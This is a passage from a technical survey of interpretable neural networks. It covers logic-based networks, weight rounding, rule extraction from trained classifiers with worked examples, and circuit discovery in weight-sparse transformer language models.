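Ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros, so DR-Net learns a separate on-off switch for each weight and penalizes the expected number and length of rules. The switches use a method from Louizos and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues later tried in place of top-k zeroing. A second layer, whose weights are 0 or 1, joins the selected rules with OR. Training alternates between the layers, with 1,000 passes through the data for each.

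Qiao and colleagues use a modified straight-through estimator for the remaining rounding, which is in the neurons' outputs. They set the slope to zero when y is below 0, as in a ReLU, and report that this improves performance. DR-Net was 84.4% accurate in classifying telescope signals, 83.0% in predicting incomes from census data and 69.7% in judging credit applications. An ordinary six-layer network reached 87.1%, 84.3% and 70.6%.

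#### Logical Neural Networks and Neural Logic Networks

Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, do not round at all. A person supplies the logical formulas, and each neuron represents one operation in them. Weights cannot be negative, and further constraints make the neuron agree with ordinary logic when its inputs are clearly true or false. In the strictest case, an OR neuron with threshold β satisfies

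w ≥ β for every input, and β ≥ 1

Any single true input is then enough to make the output true, whether its weight is 1 or 1.7. The weights still reflect the inputs' importance when the inputs are only partly true. However, no weight can reach zero, so training cannot drop an input. Riegel and colleagues offer a different activation function that removes this restriction.

Their experiments tested reasoning, so they produced no classification accuracy to compare with that of the other networks. On a benchmark of questions about a fictional university, the network found all the correct answers and no wrong ones. It also proved all 25 common-sense theorems in a set chosen to exclude features the system did not yet support.

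*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) lets weights range from −1 to 1 and interprets them as probabilities. A weight of 0.8 into an AND neuron means an 80% belief that the input is necessary, and −0.8 means an 80% belief that its absence is necessary. For positive weights, the formula is the same as in the Multilayer Logical Perceptron. A negative weight w on an input x contributes a factor of 1 − abs(w) · x, so the network doesn't need a second copy of every input to represent "not x". Each neuron also has a bias to account for relevant facts missing from the data. For example, if the data show that an object is a ball but not what color it is, the bias can represent the chance that a ball is green.

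Perreault and colleagues round the weights to −1, 0 or 1 after training. They concede that the probability formulas treat neurons in a layer as independent, which is usually false. When the inputs are true or false, the weights are whole numbers and the biases allow for no missing facts, the formulas become ordinary logic and the assumption no longer matters. They report better results than earlier methods at recovering Boolean networks, systems of on-off variables that control one another. Their network learned the exact rules for winning tic-tac-toe from finished boards, whereas the Rule-based Representation Learner spread those rules over many neurons and its final layer.

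### When to round

Rounding once at the end is the simplest choice, and its success seems to depend heavily on depth. The collapse to an average F1 of 47.3 occurred in networks with four logical layers. When Bergamin and colleagues searched for the best settings for each dataset, they chose two logical layers and no random binarization for four of the seven datasets. The table compares F1 on those four, with rounding only at the end in both columns.

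| Dataset | Four layers (Wang and colleagues, 2019) | Two layers (Bergamin and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank marketing | 46.9 | 71.8 |
| Telescope signals | 39.2 | 79.5 |
| Mushroom | 34.4 | 100.0 |
| Wine | 97.8 | 93.2 |

The comparison somewhat favors the shallow networks, because they are the best of several settings. Still, the gaps on the first three datasets are large, and they are consistent with how rounding errors spread. When a neuron wrongly outputs 1, it gives a false input to every neuron after it.

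Rounding in every forward pass avoids this surprise, since the loss is always computed on the network that people will eventually read. But the gradient must then be approximated, and whether the approximation is good enough depends on the neurons. Wang and colleagues (2023) trained their Rule-based Representation Learner with several methods on six datasets. Straight-through training failed to converge. Random binarization and ProxQuant, which penalizes weights for being far from whole numbers, did not converge well either, because the unrounded network they optimize behaves differently from the rounded one. Gradient grafting learned fastest and most steadily. This is the most direct comparison of rounding methods on one kind of network, although Wang and colleagues invented grafting themselves and measured training loss rather than accuracy on new data.

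Gradual rounding has worked best in very small networks. C-MLP2LN trains only one or a few neurons at a time, which makes it practical to monitor the error, back off when the pressure on the weights is too high, and let the remaining weights adjust before the final rounding. A large network would need to automate that check, and Leandro's collapsed runs show that a fixed schedule can fail badly without it.

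## Reading rules out of the trained network

Once training has left a network with few connections and simple weights, someone still has to turn them into statements a person can follow. This process is called rule extraction, and for small classifiers the statements are usually IF-THEN rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988 and counts 81 methods for networks in which signals travel only from input to output.

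### Using the weights or only the answers

A program can use the weights to work out when each neuron fires, then chain the resulting rules together from input to output. Or it can ignore the weights, feed the network many inputs and look for rules that reproduce its outputs.

Having few weights helps mainly with the neuron-by-neuron approach. A neuron with 20 true-or-false inputs has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 input combinations to check, while a neuron with 3 inputs has 8. Fifty neurons with 3 inputs each take only 400 checks, however many inputs the whole network has. A program that uses only the network's outputs has to treat the network as one unit, so a network with 60 inputs has about 10¹⁸ combinations, even if no neuron has more than 3 inputs.

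Simple weights reduce the work further. If all 20 weights are 1 or −1, the neuron's output depends only on how many of its conditions hold, so there are 21 cases to check instead of a million.

Methods that use only the network's answers rely on samples or shortcuts. *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding* (Duch, Setiono and Żurada, 2004) describes several. An early method by Saito and Nakano tried only input combinations that occurred in the training data, and some of its rules were too general. Gallant's method checked every value of the inputs that a rule left out, which made the rules correct but often too specific. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN grows a decision tree (a series of questions about the input) and uses the network to label as many extra examples as the tree needs. Duch and colleagues rate such trees as the best at matching a network's answers.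 TREPAN works on any classifier, but its rules don't show which neurons produced an answer.

### Searching for sufficient inputs

The basic way to extract rules from the weights is to search for sets of inputs that are enough to make a neuron fire. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call this the subset method. It assumes that every neuron is either almost fully on or almost fully off, so each connection contributes its whole weight or nothing. The method looks for single inputs that guarantee firing, then pairs, then larger sets, and finally deletes every rule that a more general one covers.

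Suppose inputs B, C and D have weights of 2, input E has a weight of −2, and the neuron fires when the sum exceeds 3. B and C together contribute 4, but E could lower the sum to 2, so this pair is not enough. Four sets of three conditions are:

- B, C and D
- B, C and not E
- B, D and not E
- C, D and not E

The set of all four conditions also works, but it is redundant.

The signs of the weights shorten the search. Ignoring the signs, each of 20 inputs could appear in a rule, appear negated or be absent, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, candidate rules. But an input with a positive weight never needs to appear negated, because it can only help the neuron fire, and an input with a negative weight appears only negated. That leaves 2²⁰, or about a million, candidates, and the number still doubles with each additional input.

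Saito and Nakano capped the number of conditions per rule. Towell and Shavlik objected that some problems need long rules, and they estimated that even the lowest safe cap for one of their problems could require considering more than 100,000 sets of conditions. They limited the number of rules instead. Their test networks had to recognize two kinds of site in DNA: promoters, where the reading of a gene begins, and splice junctions, where cells cut out superfluous DNA. From a promoter network with about 3,000 connections, the search produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions in total.

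### M-of-N rules

The four rules in the example above can be written as one M-of-N rule, "at least three of the four conditions B, C, D and not E". An M-of-N rule is an AND when M equals N and an OR when M is 1. It can replace many ordinary rules. For example, "at least 10 of these 20 conditions" is equivalent to 184,756 separate AND rules.

Towell and Shavlik extract such rules as follows:

1. Group each neuron's connections by weight, merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other.
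2. Replace every weight with its group's average.
3. Remove the groups that don't affect whether the neuron fires.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, because the earlier steps may have changed when neurons fire.
5. Write each neuron as a rule and simplify it where possible.

One of their examples has four connections with weights near 1.1 and three with weights near 6.1. Suppose the threshold is 11. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which is too little, while two strong inputs add up to 12.2. The weak inputs therefore never matter, and the rule is "at least two of the three strong inputs". With two important groups the result is longer. A neuron that adds 5.1 for each true input among B, C, D and E and 3.5 for each among X, Y and Z, and fires above 10, needs three rules:

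- at least two of B, C, D and E
- one of B, C, D and E, and two of X, Y and Z
- all of X, Y and Z

If a neuron would need more than five rules, the method leaves its weights in place, and the reader has to do the arithmetic.

Replacing each weight in a group with the group's average gives the closest set of equal weights, so step 2 is a projection applied after training. Training the weights toward −1, 0 and 1 makes this step unnecessary, because any neuron with such weights and true-or-false inputs is already an M-of-N rule.

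On promoters, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks they came from and clearly more accurate than rules from C4.5, the standard decision tree algorithm. On splice junctions, they did slightly better than the networks and about as well as C4.5. There were also fewer extracted rules than textbook rules that Towell and Shavlik had used to set up the networks. That setup made extraction easier because each hidden neuron started with a name and a meaning, which neurons in a randomly initialized network don't have. The method assumes that training preserves those meanings. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) later extended M-of-N extraction to deep image networks.

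### Pruning before extraction

Setiono and Liu reduced the number of connections before extracting rules. Kamruzzaman and Hasan (2010), in *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks*, summarize this method in three phases. Training with weight decay makes the important connections stand out. Pruning then deletes the others as long as the network stays accurate. Finally, each hidden neuron's continuous output is replaced with one of a few typical values, so that two hidden neurons with three typical values each have only nine combinations. The method generates rules that predict the network's answer from these combinations and rules that predict each typical value from the inputs, then merges the two sets.

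This works only if each hidden neuron keeps few inputs. When a neuron keeps too many, the method in Setiono's *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (1997) trains and prunes a new, smaller network whose outputs are that neuron's typical values. It repeats the process until every hidden neuron has few enough inputs. Setiono reports reasonably compact and accurate rules for problems in molecular biology and signal processing.

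Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, found that the rules they extracted from neural networks were comparable to those of decision trees in accuracy, number and length. This is a mixed result, because decision trees are readable without extraction and quicker to train. Extraction is most worthwhile when the network has learned a pattern that a tree would miss, as on the promoter data, or when people want to understand a network already in use.

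### When a neuron is exactly AND or OR

Inputs to Leandro's networks can be partly true, so counting the conditions that hold is not enough. The networks use Łukasiewicz logic, a logic of partial truth. In this logic, a neuron with p weights of 1, n weights of −1 and a bias b is exactly the AND of its conditions if b = 1 − p, and the OR if b = n.

To prove this for two inputs, take a weight of 1 on x and −1 on y, so that p and n are both 1. With b = 1 − p = 0, the sum is x − y. It can't exceed 1, so the upper limit has no effect and the output is max(0, x − y). The definition of AND, u AND v = max(0, u + v − 1), gives the same result:

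x AND (NOT y) = max(0, x + (1 − y) − 1) = max(0, x − y)

With b = n = 1, the sum is x − y + 1. It can't fall below 0, so the output is min(1, x + (1 − y)), which is the definition of x OR (NOT y).

Any other whole-number bias makes this two-input neuron constant. A neuron with m inputs has m whole-number biases that don't make it constant, and for m of 2 or more, only two of them give an AND or an OR. With ten inputs, for example, eight of the ten give neither. Neurons with few connections are therefore more likely to yield exact formulas, and those formulas are shorter.

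When neither condition holds, Leandro's program splits the neuron into a chain of two-input neurons whose biases add up to the original one. It tries every possible split, compares each candidate with the original on a grid of truth values, and keeps the one with the highest similarity,

λ = exp(−average absolute difference)

which is 1 for a perfect match. Consider a neuron with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1. With true-or-false inputs, it fires when at least two of x, y and z are true. One candidate is "(x OR y) AND z", which is wrong only when x and y are true and z is false. Another is "(x AND y) OR z", which is wrong only when z alone is true. Each is wrong in one of eight cases, so λ is exp(−0.125), or 0.88, for both. The choice between them is arbitrary, and a reader who sees only the selected formula would draw a false conclusion about z. An M-of-N rule would describe the same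 neuron exactly.

### Working through the heart disease formula

Leandro extracted a formula for heart disease that uses 5 of 22 inputs, all scaled to run from 0 to 1:

- resting blood pressure
- ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical signal during exercise
- the number of major vessels narrowed by more than half
- the maximum heart rate
- whether the patient's chest-pain category is "asymptomatic" (1) or not (0)

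If "clip" means limiting a number to between 0 and 1, the network's weights give

- n1 = clip(1 − pressure − ST depression − vessels)
- n5 = clip(heart rate − vessels − asymptomatic)
- disease = clip(1 − n1 − n5)

All three neurons meet the condition for AND, so the formula is exact, although Leandro describes the MONK-3 formula below as the only exact one. For n5, p is 1 and the bias b is 0, which equals 1 − p. Leandro cites the condition for OR here, b = n, but n5 does not meet it because n is 2.

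| | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blood pressure | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| ST depression | 0.42 | 0 |
| Narrowed vessels | 1 | 0 |
| Heart rate | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Asymptomatic | 1 | 0 |
| n1 before clipping | 1 − 0.64 − 0.42 − 1 = −1.06 | 1 − 0.27 − 0 − 0 = 0.73 |
| n1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| n5 before clipping | 0.29 − 1 − 1 = −1.71 | 0.79 − 0 − 0 = 0.79 |
| n5 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Disease before clipping | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.73 − 0.79 = −0.52 |
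| Disease | 1 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, Patient A counts as ill and Patient B as healthy, which is correct for both.

Paraphrasing the formula in words is riskier than calculating with it. In Leandro's paraphrase, a patient counts as ill when neither n1 (a group of low-risk signs) nor n5 (a group of signs of a strong heart) holds. For a patient with a blood pressure of 0.4, ST depression of 0.3, a heart rate of 0.3 and zeros elsewhere, n1 and n5 are both 0.3, so most readers would conclude that neither group holds and so that the patient is ill. But the disease score is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the patient counts as healthy, because the formula adds the two weak reasons together and the paraphrase doesn't show this.

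Leandro reports that the formula is 85.0% accurate on 61 test patients, 37 of them healthy. However, the reported rates fit 60 patients, 36 of them healthy. The formula would then be correct for 21 of 24 ill patients (87.5%) and 30 of 36 healthy ones (83.3%), or 51 of 60 overall (85.0%). No whole number of correct answers out of 37 gives 83.3%.

A bigger problem is that the formula's origin is unclear. Leandro attributes it to the proximal method, but all ten proximal runs in the main comparison ended up giving every patient the same answer and scored 60.0%. If the formula comes from an additional run, its 85.0% score could be the best of several attempts. The score is also uncertain by about nine points in either direction because it was measured on only 60 patients.

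*Logical rules extracted from data* (Duch, 2010) gives a set of rules for the same disease that is 85.5% accurate overall and also includes the number of narrowed vessels. This makes it more plausible that the input matters, but it doesn't show where the formula came from.

### Checking the MONK-3 formula

MONK-3 is an artificial problem about robots with a known answer, so one can compare an extracted rule with the truth. Leandro's best network gave

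NOT (body shape OR jacket color)

with an accuracy of 97.2%. The two names presumably stand for particular values, "octagonal body" and "blue jacket". Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to wrong labels that the designers of the problem added as noise.

The dataset's description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, contradicts this. It places the 5% noise in the training set only, and it gives the true rule, which in words is

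(jacket not blue AND body not octagonal) OR (jacket green AND holding a sword)

Leandro's formula matches the part before the OR. That part already covers green jackets on other bodies, so the cases the formula misses must have a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MONK's Problems* (1992), the six attributes have 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 2 possible values, which makes 432 combinations. The missed cases fix three attributes and leave free those with 3, 2 and 2 values. That gives 3 · 2 · 2 = 12 cases, or 2.8% of the 432, which matches the missing share.

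The score of Leandro's collapsed networks is further evidence that the test labels contain no noise. These networks gave every MONK-3 case the same answer and scored 47.2%. The true rule covers 228 of the 432 combinations and excludes the other 204, which is also 47.2%.

The network therefore missed part of the rule, and a reader who accepts the noise explanation would have no reason to look for it. The omission is understandable, because the second part of the rule probably affects only three or four of the 122 training examples, while about six have wrong labels. Duch lists several other methods that score exactly 97.2%. C-MLP2LN, the gradual rounding method, reaches 100%, but its rules contain 33 elementary conditions, compared with four in the true rule.

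### Accuracy against length: the mushroom rules

C-MLP2LN adds rules one at a time, so readers can see how many more rules are needed for extra accuracy. Duch gives the rules for a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, 48.2% of which are poisonous or not recommended for eating. A mushroom counts as poisonous if any rule applies.

| Rule added | Total conditions | Accuracy | Poisonous mushrooms missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
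| Odor is not almond, anise or none | 3 | 98.5% | 120 |
| Spore print is green | 4 | 99.4% | 48 |
| No odor, stalk scaly below the ring, and stalk not brown above the ring | 7 | 99.9% | 8 |
| Grows among leaves and has a white cap | 9 | 100% | 0 |

The second rule catches 72 more mushrooms with one condition. The third catches 40 with three, and the fourth catches 8 with two. The first two rules could be enough for understanding the data, but someone deciding which mushrooms to eat would need all four.

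Longer rule sets are not necessarily more accurate. Another extraction method, BRAINNE, produced 300 rules with more than 8,000 conditions and was 91% accurate. On the Iris dataset, Duch and colleagues could classify one more flower correctly only by replacing one rule with four new ones containing 11 conditions, which they regard as a clear sign of overfitting.

### How measures of rule quality can mislead

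Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rules give the right answer, so it treats all errors alike. The first mushroom rule is 98.5% accurate, but all its errors are poisonous mushrooms classified as edible. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the rules describe the network. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules were more accurate than the networks they came from, so they must have given different answers from those networks in some cases.

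Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules and the network give the same answer, right or wrong. It is the more relevant measure for anyone who wants to understand the network, but it can be high just because both are right most of the time. If a network and an unrelated set of rules are each right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, they agree in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases.

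It is therefore useful to measure agreement separately where the network is wrong. Towell and Shavlik did this on their training examples:

| Rules | Agreement overall | Where the network is right | Where the network is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promoters, subset | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions, subset | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |

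The overall figure for M-of-N rules on promoters can't be quite right, because it is higher than both of the figures it combines, but the rules clearly reproduce the networks' correct answers and few of their mistakes. Reading them would therefore usually reveal nothing about why a network fails. High fidelity also doesn't make a network useful. If a network calls every patient healthy, the rule "always healthy" has 100% fidelity to it.

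The number of rules is an easy measure of readability, but it depends on how one writes the rules. "At least 10 of these 20 conditions" counts as one rule, although it is equivalent to 184,756 simple ones. Some researchers report fewer rules with the same content by describing the edible mushrooms instead of the poisonous ones. For this reason Duch and colleagues prefer to count conditions. Even that count ignores how hard each condition is to use. The heart disease formula has only six conditions, but a reader has to know how partial truths add up.

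Stability across training runs suggests that a rule reflects the data and not the random starting weights. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define a similar measure, consistency, as whether rules from different training sessions make the same predictions. Rules can make the same predictions but explain them differently. On the mushroom data, a decision tree produced the same first two rules as C-MLP2LN, but its other two use gill size instead of cap color. Both sets classify all 8,124 mushrooms correctly, so the data can't show which explanation is better.

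Stable rules can also be weak. Duch and colleagues describe a single rule that predicts breast cancer will return if the tumor is highly malignant and has spread to more than two lymph nodes. The rule appears in many splits of the data and is 76.2% accurate, compared with 70.3% for always predicting no recurrence. A set of three rules reaches 77.6% on the data used to find it but only 73.5% in cross-validation, which tests rules on cases held back from training. The single rule is shorter, more stable and more reliable, but it identifies only 27 of the 85 patients whose cancer came back.

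## Finding circuits in a weight-sparse transformer

A short set of rules can completely describe a small classifier but not a language model, which is too large even after training has removed nearly all its connections. The weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues compared have between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Someone who spent one minute on each weight of the sparsest model would need more than seven working years, and would still have to work out how the weights act together.

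Gao and colleagues study one behavior at a time and look for the circuit that produces it. The circuit must work for every prompt of a given type and consist of individual neurons and channels. Some earlier searches treated a whole attention head as one part, which left the head's workings unexplained.

### Twenty two-choice tasks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks about Python code. In each one, the model reads the start of a piece of code and must choose between two continuations. The prompts come in pairs, one for each answer. In the quotation task, for example, the two prompts differ only in whether the string opens with a single or a double quote mark.

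| What the answer depends on | Possible continuations |
| --- | --- |
| Which quote mark opened the string | Single or double quote mark |
| Whether a list is inside another list | `]]` or `]` |
| Whether the line began with `for` or `while` | `in` or a colon |
| Whether the line reads `while True` or `return True` | Colon or new line |
| Whether a variable started out as a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
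| Whether a file's name suggests reading or writing | `'r'` or `'w'` |
| Whether a loop has one or two variables | `range` or `enumerate` |

The tasks are easy to score because each has only one right answer. They also test a narrow part of what the model has learned, mostly syntax rules that a person could state in a sentence.

### How pruning finds a circuit

Pruning here means switching off nodes in a trained model, without changing its weights, to find out which nodes a task needs. Each place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel counts as a separate node. The method doesn't select edges separately, so the circuit includes every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes.

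For a given model and task, the steps are:

1. Give every node a number between −1 and 1. The node is on if its number is above zero and off otherwise. The numbers start near 0.1, so nearly all nodes start on.
2. Run the model on 64 pairs of prompts. A node that is off always outputs its average activation over the training data.
3. Add the loss on the task to a small charge for each node that is on.
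4. Compute a slope for each node's number, using the slope of a sigmoid in place of the on-off step's, much as the straight-through estimator does for rounded weights.
5. Update the numbers with AdamW, clip them to the range from −1 to 1, and return to step 2.
6. When training ends, adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is exactly 0.15.
7. Rescale and shift the model's final scores to correct its confidence.

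A loss of 0.15 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 86%. An even guess between the two answers would give a loss of 0.69. The penalty per node starts at 0.0001 before tuning, so at that setting switching off a node is worthwhile only if doing so raises the task loss by less than 0.0001.

Replacing a node's value with its average preserves the node's constant contribution and removes only its response to the prompt. If a channel is always close to 3, later layers may depend on that value, and setting it to zero would disturb them even though the channel carries no information about the task.

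Gao and colleagues are unsure whether the rescaling in step 7 is justified. Removing nodes often makes a model's predictions too confident or not confident enough, and rescaling corrects this. But the original model contains no such correction, so the circuit's performance depends partly on something added from outside the model.

Pruning has eight settings, and their best values differ between models and tasks. An automated search therefore does 32 rounds of eight pruning runs for each model and task, which makes 256 runs for one task and 5,120 for all 20 tasks on one model. The first rounds usually give poor results, and the later ones are much better. The size of the circuit found depends partly on how thorough the search is, so a short search can make a model look more complicated than it is.

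This method finds much smaller circuits than a simpler one that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the task loss, but it keeps some nodes that contribute almost nothing. It also gives the query and key sides of a channel separate switches, although one is usually useless without the other. Gao and colleagues would now give each pair a single switch, and they would prefer to prune edges directly.

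### The 16-fold comparison

The 16-fold difference in circuit size comes from comparing a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on general Python code, and the ratio was similar for other target losses. Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by its number of edges and took the geometric mean over the tasks, which limits the influence of a few very large circuits. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 edges is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

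Some of this difference comes from counting edges. Suppose a circuit contains ten residual channels and ten neurons that read from them. In a dense model, every neuron reads from every channel, so the circuit has 100 edges. If each neuron in a sparse model reads from only one of the channels, the circuit has ten. Counting edges therefore favors the sparse model even if both models need the same number of nodes.

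Drori's replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, avoids this problem by counting nodes. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the two tasks that required choosing the right pronoun. On the third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. Counting edges therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage, which varies with the task.

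Gao and colleagues also tested the reverse of pruning by fixing the circuit's nodes at their averages and leaving the rest of the model intact. This severely damaged performance on the task, so the model needs those nodes to do it well. Pruning had already shown that they can do the task without the other nodes. Neither test establishes that the nodes work the same way inside the full model as in the pruned one, and Drori found cases in which they don't.

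Even the smaller circuits are usually too large to read at a glance. In the comparison of sparse models of different sizes, the average circuit had roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits from two models because they looked simple, so these are favorable cases rather than typical ones. They spent about one researcher-day on each circuit, removing leftover nodes by hand and testing their description of each node by changing its activation and observing the effect.

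### Closing a string, edge by edge

The simplest of the three circuits predicts which quote mark closes a string. The tokens that matter combine a parenthesis with a quote mark, as in `print("hello")`, where `("` and `")` are one token each. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges:

| Edge | From | To | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Residual channel 207 | Neuron 863 | Detects a double quote mark |
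| 2 | Residual channel 205 | Neuron 2790 | Detects a single quote mark |
| 3 | Neuron 863 | Residual channel 985 | Signals that a string opens here |
| 4 | Neuron 2790 | Residual channel 985 | Signals the same for a single quote mark |
| 5 | Neuron 863 | Residual channel 460 | Makes the channel positive for a double quote mark |
| 6 | Neuron 2790 | Residual channel 460 | Makes the channel negative for a single quote mark |
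| 7 | Residual channel 985 | Key channel | Marks the opening token as the place to attend to |
| 8 | Residual channel 460 | Value channel | Supplies the type of quote mark |
| 9 | Value channel | Residual channel 83 | Delivers the type to the last token |

The two neurons are in the model's first MLP layer, and the key and value channels belong to one attention head in layer 10. The twelfth node is the query channel that goes with the key, and it needs no incoming edge because its value is nearly constant. Channels 985 and 460 each count as two nodes because one layer writes to them and another reads from them.

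The circuit needs separate channels for where the string opened and for which quote mark opened it. To see why, suppose that channel 985 is 1 at the opening token and 0 everywhere else, while channel 460 is 1 there for a double quote mark and −1 for a single one. Suppose also that the query and key give the opening token an attention score of 8 and each of 20 other tokens a score of 0. Attention shares are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the opening token receives

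e⁸ / (e⁸ + 20) ≈ 99.3%

of the attention. The head then copies 0.993 or −0.993 to the last token, and the sign determines the closing mark. Without the key, all 21 tokens would receive equal attention and the signal would shrink to 0.048 or −0.048. It would become weaker still in longer strings.

To test the claim that the query is constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across all their training data. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant therefore preserves about 82% of the query's contribution. The remaining 18% suggests that variation in the query is useful somewhere in the data, though perhaps not in this task.

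In ordinary code, the head makes channel 83 positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, so the channel's meaning is not limited to the prompts used for pruning. The researchers chose this example because it is clear, and other nodes have less consistent meanings.

### Counting brackets, and two predicted failures

In the bracket task, the model has to close a list with `]`, or with `]]` if the list is inside another list. The circuit comes from a different model, which has about 400 million weights, including the zeros, and is publicly available through OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

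Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that the circuit works in three steps:

1. **Detect.** The token for an opening bracket activates three residual channels. A value channel in layer 2 adds them up, so it is active at every opening bracket.
2. **Average.** The head's query is close to zero, so it attends equally to all earlier tokens. It writes the average of the value channel to residual channel 1249, where a higher number stands for deeper nesting.
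3. **Apply a threshold.** A head in layer 4 uses this number as its query. The head has an attention sink, which competes with the tokens for attention. Below a certain nesting depth the sink takes nearly all of it and the head writes almost nothing. Above that depth the head writes a signal for `]]`.

The sink can turn a gradual quantity into a nearly binary one. If only one other token shares attention with the sink, that token gets 99.3% of the attention when its score is 5 points above the sink's and 0.7% when it is 5 points below.

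The circuit's weak point is that it measures the average number of opening brackets per token, which is a poor substitute for counting how many lists are still open. The numbers below are invented and use a threshold of 0.07.

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | `]]` |
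| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 26 | 0.077 | `]]`, wrong |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 30 | 0.067 | `]`, wrong |

Both mistakes occur in the real model. Gao and colleagues put a comment reading "Don't get distracted:" and an opening bracket before a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets. They also gave the model nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew longer, channel 1249 weakened and the model began to predict a single bracket.

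These results are stronger evidence than a low task loss. Pruning selects nodes for their score on the task's own prompts, but the explanation predicted mistakes on new kinds of prompt. The full model also made the mistake on long lists, so pruning did not cause it.

Gao and colleagues report that dense models of similar ability also make errors on long lists. This suggests that the dense models use a similar average, which would make the sparse model a useful guide to them. But a different mechanism could also fail on long lists. Tracing the mechanism inside a dense model would show whether it uses such an average.

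The three-step account leaves out some parts of the model. Attention layer 3 also writes to channel 1249 and amplifies the signal from layer 2. Gao and colleagues removed this contribution and scaled up the signal from layer 2 to compensate. They did the same with the last MLP layer, which strengthens the signal for `]]`. This rescaling can hide superposition, because it treats a part that has several functions as if it only duplicated another part.

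They therefore tested whether each part was redundant by replacing its output with a linear function of the earlier signal. The numbers are increases in loss per token on general Python code.

| Part | Output set to zero | Output replaced with a linear function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 3's contribution to channel 1249 | 0.004 | 0.0007 |
| Last MLP layer | 0.000269 | 0.000058 |

In both cases, the replacement avoids about four fifths of the damage, so the parts are mostly redundant. But the simplified circuit does not exactly reproduce what the model does.

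### Tracking the type of a variable

Another task tests whether the model keeps track of a variable's type. The variable, `current`, starts as either a set or an empty string, and should later be followed by `.add` if it is a set or `+=` if it is a string. When `current` appears again many lines later, the model must get its type from the earlier token, `set()` or `""`, which doesn't contain the variable's name.

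The circuit uses two attention heads to track the variable's type. When the code defines the variable, a head in layer 4 copies the name `current` onto the token that shows the type, either `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to that earlier token because it carries the same name, and copies the type from there to the position being processed.

This account covers four query-key channels and three value channels. Gao and colleagues consider it a partial explanation because the circuit does not break down into a few parts that each have a clear meaning. OpenAI adds that such partial explanations can still predict the model's behavior.

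### Reading the model without choosing a task

The search for each of the three circuits began with a task chosen in advance. If researchers could instead start at any neuron and follow its edges, they might also find behavior that nobody expected. Gao and colleagues therefore counted the edges that connect each circuit's main components to the rest of the network.

| Circuit | Main components | Edges to the rest of the network | Outlook for tracing it without a task |
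| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String closing | Two neurons, one query-key channel, one value channel | 41, including the 9 in the circuit | Optimistic |
| Bracket counting | Six channels | 283 | Probably difficult |
| Variable type | Four query-key channels, three value channels | 100 | Possibly difficult |

The figure for bracket counting excludes 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the simplified account leaves out. These add 1,217 edges, for a total of 1,500. The simplified diagram has only four. Readers can pick out the few connections to follow because they know the task, and otherwise they would have to consider all the others as possible paths.

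For string closing, 32 of the 41 edges are not part of the explanation. They may serve other behaviors or do very little. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined some of them with their automated method, which does not depend on a task. Neuron 863 has four nonzero input weights and neuron 2790 has three, but the circuit uses only one of each neuron's input weights.

The method scores a description by how much of the weight's effect it accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0.75 is a pass. The two weights in the circuit scored 0.99 and 0.98. Three of the other five also passed, although one has too small an effect for a reliable score. The remaining two scored 0.34 and 0. These results support the view that the two neurons respond to quote marks generally, and they show that a program can find meaningful weights without being given the task.

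The same work shows that whether a weight seems interpretable can depend on what its description is allowed to mention. Another weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote mark while the string is still open. When descriptions could mention only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When they could also mention the eight tokens before it, the best score rose to 0.83, so a search limited to single tokens would have wrongly classified the weight as meaningless.

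Looking at single weights can also reveal distinctions within a neuron. One neuron in the same model responds mainly to numbers. Its nine input weights have different roles, with separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

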